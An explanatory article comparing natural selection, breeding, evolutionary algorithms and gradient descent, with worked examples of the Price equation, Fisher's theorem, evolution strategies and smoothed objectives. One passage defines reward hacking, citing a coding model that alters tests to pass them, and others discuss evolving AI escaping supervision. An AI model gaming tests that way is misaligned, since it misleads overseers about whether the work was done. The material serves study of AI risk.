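# Evolutionary search and gradient-based training: how fast generations run, what each method optimises, and how unintended traits arise

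## Selection, gradient descent and the question of unintended traits

Evolution by selection and training by gradient descent both improve a complicated system through a long series of small changes that nobody designs individually. Selection shaped every living species, and people have used it on crops and livestock for thousands of years and on computer programs since the middle of the twentieth century. Gradient descent trains nearly all modern neural networks, including large language models, the text-predicting networks used in chatbots.

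Biological evolution took billions of years to produce human intelligence, which nobody intended. A computer can run a generation far faster than an animal can reproduce. If engineers ran selection at that speed, could intelligence, or some other trait that nobody wanted, arise in the same way? Would the answer change if they trained the system by gradient descent, as they mostly do? Here, an *unintended trait* is a property that selection or training produced although the people running it did not aim at it. Strictly, the term does not apply to evolution in the wild, where nobody aims at anything.

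### Variation, heredity and selection

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three principles: individuals in a population differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in this respect. Wherever all three hold, the make-up of the population changes over time.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* mentions wolves whose long legs help them catch prey. To add some invented numbers, suppose that 50 of 100 wolves have long legs and the rest have short ones. Long-legged wolves leave three surviving pups on average, short-legged wolves leave two, and (ignoring that wolves have two parents) every pup has its parent's legs. The next generation contains 150 long-legged wolves and 100 short-legged ones, so the long-legged share rises from 50% to 60%. It reaches 69% after two generations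 and 98% after ten. The population changed because long-legged wolves left more surviving pups, without any wolf's legs growing longer during its life.

Without new variation, this process would stop once every wolf had long legs. Mutations, which are copying errors in DNA, supply that variation. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, describes them as small, random and approximately reversible. Most mutations that affect an organism's ability to reproduce reduce it. A *generation* is one round of producing variants, testing them and choosing which to copy. In the wild, the testing and choosing happen through organisms living and dying.

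In biology, *fitness* is expected reproductive success, which is three for the long-legged wolves and two for the others. The word "expected" matters because Herbert Spencer's slogan "survival of the fittest" would be empty if "the fittest" only meant "those that survived". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as the classical problem of fitness and discusses one well-known reply, the propensity interpretation. On this view, fitness is a disposition to leave offspring, not the number actually left, so a long-legged wolf killed by lightning as a cub had high fitness but no pups. Biologists also use a wider measure, *inclusive genetic fitness*, which is an organism's effect on the spread of its genes, counting relatives in proportion to shared genes. A full sibling counts for a half and a first cousin for an eighth.

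Selection on one trait often changes other traits that share a basis with it. If some of the same genes increase both hen size and egg size, a breeder who selects only for bigger eggs will end up with bigger hens too. Geneticists call this a *correlated response*.

### Parameters, loss and gradient descent

A neural network consists of layers of simple computing units joined by connections of different strengths. The strengths are numbers, and they make up most of the network's *parameters*, the values that determine its output for any input. A large language model has billions of parameters, and training means finding good values for them.

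The simplest example has one parameter, *w*, and a model that multiplies its input by *w*. The training data consist of a single case, in which the input is 2 and the right answer is 6. The *loss* is the number that gradient training reduces, a measure of error on the training data. Here it can be the squared error, (2*w* − 6)². If *w* starts at 1, the model outputs 2 and the loss is 16. The slope of the loss at that point is −16, so raising *w* slightly will lower the loss. The trainer subtracts a small fraction of the slope, say one twentieth, from *w*, which becomes 1.8. The loss falls to 5.76. A second step takes *w* to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07, and further steps bring *w* as close to 3 as desired.

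A network with a billion parameters has a billion slopes, and the list of them is the gradient. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the whole list by working backwards through the layers with the chain rule. *Gradient descent* then changes every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. There is only one network, and the cycle repeats on it with the next batch of data.

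Selection could solve the same toy problem. The trainer would make several copies of the model with slightly different values of *w*, score each copy, keep the best and vary it again. This requires only a score for each copy, so the trainer doesn't need to calculate slopes. Neuroevolution applies the same method to the weights of a real network. Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* described the process in 2019 as starting with random weights, creating mutated offspring, testing them, and using the winners to produce the next generation.

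Many tasks can be scored but have no example answer to copy. For these, engineers often use *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which a system tries actions and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. RL on language models normally uses gradients too. One common method, *GRPO*, has the model write a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer's score with the group's average. If two out of eight answers to a sum are right, those two score above the average, and the gradient step makes answers like them more likely. A well-known problem in RL is *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. For example, a programming model rewarded when the tests pass might learn to alter the tests.

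### Four processes that are easy to confuse

*Natural selection* has no chooser. Organisms vary, some leave more offspring, and the environment makes the difference without preferring any outcome.

*Breeding* involves the same organisms and genetics, but a person chooses which animals or plants become parents, with some purpose in mind.

An *evolutionary algorithm* applies selection to candidates in a computer, such as network weights, designs or pieces of program text. The computer chooses which candidates to copy using a score that somebody defined, called "fitness". The best-known type, the *genetic algorithm*, keeps a population of candidates, copies the best with mutation or recombination, and discards the rest. *Artificial selection* covers both breeding and evolutionary algorithms, because in both, people decide which variants reproduce, either directly or through a rule they wrote.

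*Gradient training* has a written loss and no population. No candidate competes with another.

| Process | What varies | What is inherited | What decides | How long a round takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Organisms, through mutation and the reshuffling of genes | Genes | Survival and reproduction in an environment; nobody chooses | Under an hour in some bacteria, two decades or more in humans |
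| Breeding | Organisms, in the same way | Genes | A person who picks the parents | One generation of the animal or plant, usually weeks to years |
| Evolutionary algorithm | Candidate solutions, such as parameters, prompts or programs | A copy of the candidate's parameters or text | A written score | As long as it takes to run and score the candidates: a fraction of a second to hours |
| Gradient training | No rival candidates; one set of parameters changes | The whole updated set passes to the next step | The slope of a written loss | One update: milliseconds for a small network, many seconds for the largest |

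Some real systems are hard to put in one category. On Picbreeder, a website that the computer scientist Kenneth Stanley built with his students, visitors saw 15 pictures, each the output of a small network, and clicked on the one they liked. The site then mutated that picture's network to produce 15 more. This was selective breeding, though nothing was alive. An *evolution strategy* (ES) is harder to classify. It tests random perturbations of a parameter vector (the full list of a network's parameters) and moves the vector towards those that scored well. Like a genetic algorithm, it has a population and a score, but no single candidate survives, because the next vector is the old one plus a weighted average of the perturbations.

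Arguments about AI often depend on which row of the table applies. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, separate "breeder" scenarios, in which humans impose the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept the distinction but think regulators cannot use it until somebody ties it to measurable thresholds. *The Selfish Machine* calls the breeder scenario "domestication" and argues that when foresighted people select for docility or obedience, even a ruthless market need not favour selfish systems. It grants that the danger could be grave if AI systems went "feral" and reproduced without supervision. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry are less comfortable with the breeder's position. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they argue that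 a breeder of complex AI can judge only by behaviour, and that tests of behaviour may miss rare catastrophic failures.

### Which methods are in use

Developers train large language models mostly with gradients. In the first and largest phase, the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of a text. Developers then fine-tune the model for particular tasks or better behaviour. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes RL as the predominant choice for fine-tuning, with GRPO and the older PPO as the leading methods.

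Fewer researchers have used evolutionary methods than gradient-based training. In 2019 Risto Miikkulainen, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Quanta Magazine that one of neuroevolution's biggest drawbacks was the amount of computing it needed, since random changes to the weights may make a network worse before they make it better. In 2025 he, Qiu and colleagues published *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, which reported the first successful use of evolution strategies (ES) on all the parameters of models with billions of them. They tested 30 perturbed copies of a model per round, whereas earlier work with ES had tested 10,000 or more, on networks of a few million parameters at most.

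Others have since used ES where ordinary gradient training fits badly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes training models to report on their own knowledge. The score depends on how two separate outputs relate, the model's answer to a question and its "meta answer" about that answer, whereas standard gradient training works through examples one at a time. ES can score the pair together because it uses only a perturbed model's overall performance.

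Researchers also use evolutionary search on things other than a model's parameters. They evolve prompts, the written instructions that a model receives, and they evolve programs, using language models to propose the mutations. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) work with coding agents (language models set up to write and run software) that edit their own code, and the search builds a tree of modified versions. This kind of variation is no longer random. In Harris's model of such a future, an AI system designs its successors, but people still do the selecting, as in breeding, by controlling which successors get computing resources.

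### Three claims

Most arguments from evolution to AI combine three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

*Artificial generations are far faster than biological ones.* Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, made this case in TIME's *Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* in 2023. He noted that a human generation takes nine months of pregnancy and around 20 years of upbringing, that fruit flies can change measurably in fewer than ten generations, and that AI systems, free of biology, could evolve faster still. TechRadar's article on *Evolvable AI*, *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species*, went further, describing such systems as evolving "thousands or even millions of times faster" than any natural species, though the figure may be TechRadar's own. Some versions of the claim add that digital systems spread improvements differently. The forum essay *Evolution is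 dumb and slow, right?* observes that code can cross the planet within seconds, while a cell has to pass bulky DNA to a neighbour, and concludes that biological rates are no guide. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, in its announcement of *Evolvable AI*, notes that an AI system could pass on what it had acquired during use, which organisms mostly cannot do through their genes. These claims concern how many generations fit into a year and how quickly their results spread, not how much a single generation achieves.

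*Intelligence arose in evolution as a side effect.* Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, write that evolution produced human intelligence though "it was not aiming at this outcome". Selection favoured reproduction rather than intelligence as such. A bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and where most animals die young, they have little time to benefit from learning. Intelligence may well have spread by helping its owners to reproduce, in which case it was not merely a correlated response to selection on something else.

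People draw two different conclusions from the fact that evolution produced human intelligence. One is a worry that a selection process set up for some other purpose might produce intelligence unintentionally. The other is a forecast that human engineers can probably produce it too. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared evolved minds to birds and bats, which proved that heavy things could fly before people managed it. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that if an unthinking process could produce human intelligence, human engineers probably can as well. The forecast does not require engineers to copy evolution's method. Researchers count total computing in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations (FLOP per second measures a machine's speed), and estimates of the FLOP needed to copy that method are very high.

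*A system shaped by selection does not reliably have the selection criterion as its own goal.* The usual example is humans, who were shaped by selection for inclusive genetic fitness but use contraception. The claim does not depend on this example. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made it about machines in his answer to *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, a question posted by CuriousApe11 (2023) on the forum LessWrong. He wrote that a model trained with RL on some reward need not have maximising that reward as its goal, or even know what the reward is.

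In the question Byrnes was answering, CuriousApe11 pointed out that natural selection works on the brain's layout and learning rules, whereas engineers choose a network's layout and learning rule themselves and leave gradient descent to set the parameters. This difference makes it harder to apply evidence from evolution to gradient training. On that view, the closer biological counterpart of gradient descent is an animal's learning within its lifetime, and Pope stresses in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that such learning runs much faster than evolution. Byrnes broadly agreed about what evolution designs, but noted that another school, in which he placed the psychologist Steven Pinker, gives learning within a lifetime a smaller role.

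## How selection and gradient descent each produce an improvement

Under certain conditions, selection and gradient descent take the same step on average. Several researchers have proved versions of this result. It matters for unintended traits because two methods that followed the same path would end with the same side effects. However, the proofs rest on strong assumptions, which are easier to judge alongside the formula for each step.

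### The Price equation

George Price found a formula for how the average value of any trait changes from one generation to the next. Gardner (2020) derives it from definitions alone in *Price's equation made clear*.

Suppose that a parent makes up a share *q* of its generation and that its offspring make up a share *q′* of the next. Its *relative fitness*, *r*, is *q′*/*q*. This is the same as its fitness divided by the population's mean fitness, so *r* averages 1. The parent has a trait value *z*, and its offspring have *z* + Δ*z*, where Δ*z* is whatever difference arises between them. The new average of the trait is then the average of *r*(*z* + Δ*z*) over all parents. Subtracting the old average gives:

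change in mean *z* = [average of *rz* − average of *z*] + average of *r*Δ*z*

Because *r* averages 1, the bracket equals the average of the product *rz* minus the product of the two averages. Statisticians call that quantity the covariance of *r* and *z*. It is positive when parents with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. With E standing for "average", the Price equation is:

change in mean *z* = Cov(*r*, *z*) + E(*r*Δ*z*)

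The covariance is the selection term. The other part, the transmission term, covers every way in which offspring differ systematically from their parents.

We can check this with the wolves from the previous section. Let *z* be 1 for long legs and 0 for short ones, so its average is the long-legged share. Fitness was 3 for long-legged wolves and 2 for the rest, and the mean was 2.5, so relative fitness is 1.2 and 0.8. The average of *rz* is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. Subtracting the average of *z*, 0.5, gives a covariance of 0.1, so the long-legged share rises from 50% to 60%, matching the direct count. Suppose mutation gives short legs to one in ten pups of long-legged wolves. The transmission term is then 0.5 × 1.2 × (−0.1) = −0.06, and the share rises only to 54%.

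Since the equation follows from definitions, it holds for every population but yields no predictions without fitness values. Critics have compared it to saying that a football team wins by scoring more goals than its opponents. Gardner replies that a child learning football needs to know exactly that. He values the equation because it defines selection, in full generality, as a covariance between a trait and fitness. That seems right, but a definition this general cannot show that two processes it covers will behave alike.

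### Fisher's theorem

The trait in Price's equation can be fitness itself. The covariance of relative fitness with fitness is then the variance of fitness divided by mean fitness. If offspring inherit their parents' fitness exactly, the transmission term is zero and mean fitness changes by this amount.

In a population of three equally common types with fitness 1, 2 and 3, the mean fitness is 2 and the variance is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or two thirds. Variance divided by mean is one third, so mean fitness should rise from 2 to 2.33 in the next generation. Counting offspring confirms this. One parent of each type leaves six offspring in total, one with fitness 1, two with fitness 2 and three with fitness 3, and their average fitness is 14/6. Mean fitness then rises by 0.24 and 0.15 in the following two generations. The gains shrink because the fittest type makes up a growing share of the population,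 which leaves less variance. The mean approaches 3 but cannot pass it, because copying alone never produces anything fitter than the best type present at the start.

The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher called a version of this result the fundamental theorem of natural selection. His version includes only the *additive genetic variance* in fitness, which is the part explained by adding up the separate effects of genes. *The Price Equation Program* derives this restriction by splitting fitness into an inherited part and an environmental part that offspring do not receive. If half the variance among the three types came from luck, such as being born on good territory, the mean would rise by one sixth instead of one third.

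*Causal attribution by the chain rule* (Frank, 2026) explains that Fisher's fundamental theorem covers only the part of the change in mean fitness that comes from changes in gene frequencies, with each gene's average effect on fitness held fixed. Mean fitness also changes when those effects change, for example because the environment has worsened or because a gene now occurs alongside different genes. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that populations keep getting fitter. Fisher insisted in 1941 that he had never written about the evolution of mean fitness.

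Fisher's theorem does not describe the total change in mean fitness when mutation also affects it. In *The fundamental theorem of natural selection with mutations*, Basener and Sanford (2017) add mutation to Fisher's model and find that mean fitness changes by the genetic variance plus a term for mutational effects. They conclude that the original theorem has limited biological relevance, but this criticism is weaker if Fisher never meant the theorem to cover the total change. The extra term is uncontroversial because Price's equation already includes a term that covers it. If new mutations lowered the fitness of the offspring in the three-type example by 0.4 on average, selection would still add 0.33, but mean fitness would fall from 2 to 1.93.

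*A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* (Grafen, 2020) gives a formula for the total change in mean fitness. One term represents the variance that mutation supplies, and another represents stabilising selection, which favours intermediate trait values over extremes.

### The gradient step and backpropagation

If θ is the list of parameters and ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss, one step of gradient descent is:

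new θ = θ − η∇*L*

Here η is the learning rate, which was 0.05 in the earlier example with the loss (2*w* − 6)². For a small step, the loss falls by about η times the squared length of the gradient. The slope in that example was −16, so this approximation gives a fall of 12.8. The loss actually fell by 10.24, from 16 to 5.76, because the slope flattened along the way, which the formula for the step does not take into account.

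The difficult part of gradient descent is obtaining the gradient. Backpropagation does this with one run forwards through the network and one backwards. An engineer could instead nudge each parameter in turn and run the network again to see how the loss changed, but a model with a billion parameters would need a billion extra runs for a single step.

A network with two weights shows how backpropagation calculates the slope of the loss for each weight. The first weight, *a* = 0.5, multiplies an input of 2 to give 1, and the second, *b* = 2, multiplies that to give an output of 2. The right answer is 6, so the loss, here the squared error, is 16. Backpropagation starts at the output, where the slope of the loss is 2 × (2 − 6) = −8. The slope for *b* is −8 times the intermediate value of 1, or −8. The slope for the intermediate value is −8 times *b*, or −16, and the slope for *a* is −16 times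 the input, or −32. Both weights' slopes use the −8 from the output, and in a deep network each layer reuses the slopes from the layer above in the same way.

Each weight is used in one multiplication on the forward pass and about two on the backward pass, one to find its own slope and one to pass a slope back to the previous layer. Computing the whole gradient therefore takes roughly three times as much work as running the network once, however many parameters there are. The computer must also store the intermediate values, and every operation in the network must have a usable slope. *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, 2023) gives hard attention as an example of a component without one, because it picks out one part of the input instead of blending all the parts. Trainers reduce the work by computing each gradient on a small random batch of the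 data, a method called *stochastic gradient descent*, or SGD.

Frank likens backpropagation to natural selection because both trace success or failure back to underlying parts, whether parameters or genes. The likeness is loose, because backpropagation computes a slope for every parameter from a single batch, whereas an animal's death gives very little information about any one of its genes. A gene's average effect becomes clear only across many animals that carry it alongside different genes.

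### Estimating a slope from scores

An evolution strategy (ES) obtains a gradient from scores alone. Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017), in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, set out the version that OpenAI had made popular that year. The algorithm draws *N* random perturbations *v* of the parameters, each component with standard deviation σ, and scores every perturbed copy. With *f* for the score, the estimated gradient is:

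*g* = (1/*N*σ²) × the sum of *v* × *f*(θ + *v*)

The parameters then move by a learning rate times *g*. This is ascent, because a higher score is better.

Suppose the score is *f*(*x*) = −(*x* − 3)², which is highest at *x* = 3, and the search is at *x* = 0. Let σ = 0.1 and the two perturbations be 0.1 and −0.1. The scores are −8.41 and −9.61. Multiplying each by its perturbation gives −0.841 and 0.961, which add up to 0.12. Dividing by *N*σ² = 0.02 gives an estimated slope of 6. The exact slope, −2(*x* − 3), is also 6 at *x* = 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the search moves to *x* = 0.6.

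The match is exact here because the function is a simple parabola and the two tests lie symmetrically about the starting point. With only one test, the formula gives a badly wrong estimate, either −84.1 from the test at 0.1, which has the wrong sign, or 96.1 from the other. Subtracting the unperturbed score of −9 from each test score first changes these estimates to 5.9 and 6.1.

That subtraction is the basis of an older technique called finite differences. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (Raisbeck, Allen and colleagues, 2019) proves that ES and finite differences become nearly equivalent when there are many parameters. Random perturbations of that many parameters all have almost the same length, about σ times the square root of the number of parameters. With a million parameters that is 1,000σ, give or take less than one σ. A small σ can therefore still produce a large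 jump. If the score surface curves noticeably over that distance, ES follows the slope of a smoothed score instead of the slope of the true score.

Zhang and colleagues trained a network with 3,274,634 parameters to recognise handwritten digits, and at every step compared the ES estimate of the gradient with the exact gradient. With 10,000 perturbations per step, the correlation between the two was only 3.9%, whereas exact gradients from two random batches of the data had a correlation of 39%. Yet after 2,000 steps the ES network classified 96.99% of the test images correctly, against 98.69% for one trained by SGD. The researchers then added random noise to the exact gradient until its correlation also fell to 3.9%. Training on this noisy gradient produced almost the same learning curve as ES, including its small fluctuations, so in this setting ES behaved like SGD with a lot of noise.

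### When mutation and selection follow the gradient

Plain mutation and selection involves none of this arithmetic, and still it tends uphill along the gradient.

A parent has parameters θ, and its mutant has parameters θ + *v*. The mutant replaces the parent with a probability that rises with its advantage in fitness. For a tiny mutation, the advantage is approximately ∇*f* · *v*, the slope multiplied by how far *v* goes uphill, and the probability of replacement is approximately *p* + *k*(∇*f* · *v*) for constants *p* and *k*. The average step is therefore the average of *v*(*p* + *k*(∇*f* · *v*)) over all mutations. Every mutation is as likely as its opposite, so the term with *p* cancels out, as do movements perpendicular to the gradient. This leaves an average step of approximately *k*σ²∇*f*, straight up the gradient, where σ² is the variance of the mutations in each direction. A single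 step can go in almost any direction, but the average step follows the gradient, and in this sense the process is unbiased stochastic gradient ascent.

The argument needs all of the following:

- a fitness function that stays the same throughout;
- a genome that is a fixed-length list of continuous numbers;
- mutations that are equally likely in every direction;
- mutations small enough for the surface to look straight;
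- one mutation in play at a time;
- no exchange of genes between lineages.

In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) analyse a procedure that mutates a single neural network rather than a population. Each mutation adds a random number, with standard deviation σ, to every weight. The procedure keeps the change if the loss falls, and if the loss rises by Δ*L* it keeps the change with probability e^(−βΔ*L*), where β sets how strict the selection is. They prove and test that, in the limit of small mutations, the weights follow gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, plus random noise.

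In one test they trained a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters to reproduce a sine wave. They ran the mutation procedure 100 times from the same starting point, keeping only changes that did not raise the loss. The average of the 100 resulting networks was essentially the network that gradient descent had produced, with the individual runs scattered around it. Their formulas imply that each mutation step in such a network combines about 0.4σ of movement along the gradient with about 61σ of random movement, so the correspondence is much easier to see in an average than in one run. The correspondence broke down when the mutations were large enough, although the networks could still learn at moderate mutation sizes.

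Kucharavy and colleagues describe an algorithm that tests many random changes of limited size on one batch of data and keeps the best. As the number of candidates grows without limit and the changes shrink, the selected change approaches the SGD step for that batch. The number of candidates matters because a random direction is unlikely to be close to the gradient when a network has many parameters. The paper gives a formula for the chance that a random direction falls within a given angle of the gradient. For an angle of 60 degrees, the chance is one in four with three parameters, about one in 20 million with 100, and about one in 10⁶⁴ with 1,000. Mutation and selection can still make progress in a large network, since about half of all tiny changes help a little, but no feasible number of candidates would include one that closely matched the gradient.

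One objection to all such results is that a general rule that fitter mutants win more often does not guarantee steps proportional to the slope. In ordinary gradient descent, the engineer sets a constant learning rate, so a slope ten times gentler gives a step ten times shorter. Whitelam and colleagues show that whether evolution does the same depends on how selection works. With their probabilistic rule, the effective learning rate is constant, as in the ordinary method. If selection rejects every change that raises the loss, the average step is equally long on gentle and steep slopes. Engineers sometimes rescale gradients in a similar way, so this is still a recognisable kind of gradient descent, though not the ordinary kind.

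The noise in selection is harder to match to the noise in SGD. Suppose half the training examples pull two parameters up together and the other half pull both down, so that the average slope is zero. SGD will move the two parameters together, up or down depending on the batch. Under selection on the overall score, they will drift independently, because neither affects that score. The difference narrows if selection uses the same random batches, as it does in Kucharavy and colleagues' theorem. A natural environment that varies from one generation to the next might have a comparable effect. But proving that selection amounts to gradient descent with some noise does not prove that it has the same kind of noise as SGD. Researchers have linked SGD's noise to how well trained networks handle new data.

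The methods differ more when steps are larger. At *x* = 0 on the curve −(*x* − 3)², a gradient step with a learning rate of 1.1 jumps to 6.6, where the score is worse than at the start. Strict selection would test a mutant at 6.6 and discard it. The gradient gives only the slope at *x* = 0, so it doesn't reflect how the curve changes between there and 6.6, as the mutant's score does.

### Force, metric and bias

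Frank (2025), in *The Price Equation Reveals a Universal Force–Metric–Bias Law of Algorithmic Learning*, relates the methods without assuming that mutations are tiny or that there is only one lineage. He writes the change in a list of parameters or traits as:

change in θ = *Mf* + *b* + ξ

The *force*, *f*, is the slope of performance with respect to each parameter. The *metric*, *M*, is a matrix that determines how far a given force moves the parameters in each direction. The *bias*, *b*, covers changes that do not come from the current force, such as the momentum that some training algorithms carry over from earlier steps. The term ξ is noise.

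Price's selection term, the covariance of relative fitness and a trait, can be rewritten in this form. It equals the slope of the best-fitting straight line for relative fitness against the trait, multiplied by the trait's variance. With several traits, the slopes form the force, and the variances and covariances of the traits form the metric. Price's transmission term becomes the bias.

Newton's method, a classic technique for finding the top or bottom of a curve, helps show what the metric does. It divides the slope by the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. For −(*x* − 3)² at *x* = 0, the slope is 6 and drops by 2 for every unit that *x* increases, so the method moves 6/2 = 3 units and reaches the peak in one step. With many parameters, the method multiplies the slopes by the inverse of a matrix of curvatures. Frank points out that evolution's covariance matrix occupies the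 same place in the formula as this inverse matrix.

| Method | Force | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Slope at the current point | The learning rate, equal in all directions |
| Newton's method | Slope at the current point | Inverse of the curvature |
| Natural selection | Slope of the line relating relative fitness to each trait | Variances and covariances of the traits in the population |

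Suppose two uncorrelated traits improve fitness equally, but one has a variance of 4 and the other a variance of 1. Selection moves the average of the more variable trait four times as far. Newton's method would produce the same ratio for two parameters with equal gradients if their curvatures were 1/4 and 1. Covariance between traits also matters, because selection on one trait then changes the other.

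Variance may track inverse curvature in nature, because selection removes variation quickly where fitness falls steeply on both sides of an optimum. If both the trait and the fitness function are bell-shaped, each round of selection adds the curvature of log fitness to the inverse of the variance. Starting from a variance of 1, one round leaves a variance of 1/2 if the curvature is 1, and 1/5 if it is 4. But no mechanism calculates the curvature and sets the variance to match. A population may lack variation in the direction that would most improve fitness, and strong selection makes this worse by using up the variation it acts on. Frank contrasts this with CMA-ES, an evolution strategy designed to adjust the spread of its perturbations to the estimated curvature while keeping enough variation to continue searching.

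Frank describes his law as a way of dividing up change and says it is not an empirical hypothesis, which limits the conclusions it can support. Natural selection, Newton's method and the training of a language model all fit the formula easily because each may have its own force, metric, bias and noise. The formula helps locate a difference between two methods, but methods that fit it can still differ greatly.

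### Where living populations depart from the proofs

Every condition on the list above fails somewhere in biology, with consequences of different sizes.

Genomes are strings of discrete chemical letters, so strictly speaking fitness has no slope, but this is only a mild problem. Kucharavy and colleagues describe how the biologists John Gillespie and H. Allen Orr addressed it. After a change in the environment, adaptation starts from a genome that was already doing well, and the few available mutations that improve on it belong to the extreme tail of all possible mutations. In statistical theory, such extremes follow the same few distributions almost regardless of the details. Orr showed that steps through a continuous space of traits also follow a distribution of that family, so the continuous model is a fair approximation of the discrete genome. Mutation that favours some directions over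 others is a bigger problem, because the average step then leans towards the most frequent mutations and away from the gradient.

Chance also affects which traits spread. A forest fire can kill all the deer that carry a useful new gene. In a small population, such accidents may outweigh a slight fitness advantage, so the trait becomes more or less common at random.

Recombination, the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction, breaks the simple proof because a child is no longer one parent plus a small mutation. Kucharavy and colleagues exclude algorithms that combine several candidates for this reason. If the effects of genes add up, each gene spreads or disappears according to its own average effect, and a large, freely mixing population again follows the gradient on average. But when two genes help only in combination, reshuffling keeps separating them, and selection may fail to preserve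 the pair. The population must also mix completely, because once it splits into two species it can move towards two different fitness peaks at the same time, which a single list of parameters cannot do.

Competition is the biggest problem for the picture of selection as climbing a fixed hill, because it makes the value of a trait depend on the rest of the population. For example, parents of the scarcer sex gain more grandchildren, so selection can switch from favouring daughters to favouring sons as the sex ratio changes, even if the surroundings stay the same. Forest trees grow tall to escape one another's shade, but once all of them are tall, none gets more light than before and all have spent resources on wood. The Price equation still holds in each generation, but there is no single quantity that the population increases over the long run. The closest equivalent in machine learning is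 a game-playing program trained against copies of itself, whose task becomes harder as it improves, whereas training on a fixed collection of text does not become harder in this way.

### How far the mathematics carries an argument

Whitelam and colleagues note that if two training methods take the weights along the same path, they produce the same network, which behaves the same way on inputs outside the training data. Within the limits of the proofs, an unintended trait that gradient descent would have produced should therefore also appear, on average, when engineers select among tiny mutations on the same task. Nobody can rule out a trait in a gradient-trained system merely because no candidates competed or died during training.

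The proofs match one average step of selection to one step of gradient descent, but they don't cover how many tests it takes for that average to emerge from the noise, so they don't show that the two methods are equally fast. Backpropagation gets the exact slope of a batch with about as much computation as three runs of the network, while ES in the digit experiment used 10,000 runs to get an estimate with a 3.9% correlation.

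The proofs also don't show where a long search ends up. Many settings of a large network give nearly the same loss, and which of them training reaches may depend on the starting point, the noise and the size of the steps, which are details on which the two methods differ. Arguments that infer AI systems' motives from human evolution are about these long-run outcomes. They start from competing populations that reproduce sexually in a changing world, where the conditions for the proofs do not hold. The proofs don't rule out the analogy, but the evidence for it has to come from what selection and training have produced.

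## What evolution strategies and gradient training optimise in neural networks

Gradient descent lowers the loss of a single network, while an evolution strategy (ES) raises the average score of randomly perturbed copies of that network. The two aims coincide when the perturbations are tiny, but ES may favour a different network when they are larger. Since 2025, several research groups have trained the same language models on the same scores with both ES and gradient-based RL, so the side effects of the two methods can be compared directly.

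### The average over a cloud

Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, set out the general form of what ES maximises. For the usual bell-shaped perturbations it is:

*J*(θ) = E[*f*(θ + σε)]

Here *f* is the score, θ the current parameters, σ the perturbation size, and ε a list of random numbers drawn from the standard bell curve, one for each parameter. *J* is a *smoothed objective* because its value at each point averages the scores of the surrounding points. ES follows the slope of *J*.

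Suppose the score depends on one parameter and has two bell-shaped peaks far apart, one with height 1 and standard deviation 0.1, the other with height 0.8 and standard deviation 1. A cloud centred on a peak of height *h* and standard deviation *s* has an average score of *h* × *s*/√(*s*² + σ²). With σ = 0.3, the narrow peak averages 0.1/√0.1, or 0.32, and the broad one averages 0.8/√1.09, or 0.77. The lower, broader peak is therefore much better on the average score, which ES optimises. Gradient ascent on the raw score climbs to the top of the narrow peak and stays there if it starts on that peak's slope.

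The ranking depends on σ and on the number of parameters. The narrow peak has the higher average when σ is below about 0.076. If there were ten parameters and each peak kept its width in every dimension, the averages at σ = 0.3 would be 0.00001 for the narrow peak and 0.52 for the broad one. ES may still not reach the broad peak when its average is higher, because ES also climbs from wherever it starts, and smoothing may lower the narrow peak without removing it.

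Smoothing also creates slopes where the score has none. If the score is 0 for negative *x* and 1 for positive *x*, the gradient at *x* = −0.3 is zero. But a cloud with σ = 0.3 centred there has 16% of its copies at positive *x*, and one centred at −0.2 has 25%, so the average score slopes upwards. This is useful for tasks where an answer is either right or wrong. Gradient-based RL solves the same problem by using the probability of a good answer, which changes smoothly with the parameters. GRPO therefore averages over the answers of one model, whereas ES averages over many models.

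For small perturbations, *J* is roughly *f* minus σ²/2 times the total curvature, meaning how sharply the score bends downwards, summed over all directions. ES therefore trades some score for flatness, and the engineer sets the rate of exchange by choosing σ. Sarkar and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of scores, the ES update approaches the ordinary gradient as the number of parameters, *d*, grows, provided that σ shrinks faster than 1/√*d*. A perturbation's length is about σ√*d*, so under this condition the perturbations become short.

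The preference for flatness has appeared in a real network. In a 2018 experiment described by Qiu and colleagues, Joel Lehman and colleagues trained a network of nearly 167,000 parameters with ES and with finite differences, which follow the score at a single point. When the researchers perturbed the parameters, the networks trained with ES kept more of their performance than those trained with finite differences.

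### Survival of the flattest

Biologists call a similar effect "survival of the flattest". Organisms on a tall, narrow fitness peak have many offspring, but mutation moves most of them off the peak. On a lower, broader peak, mutants are still fairly fit.

Harris gives a formula for the long-run growth rate of a population on a bell-shaped fitness peak. With one trait, peak fitness *f*max, and ν for the squared ratio of mutation size to peak width, it is:

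growth rate = *f*max × √(2/(2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))

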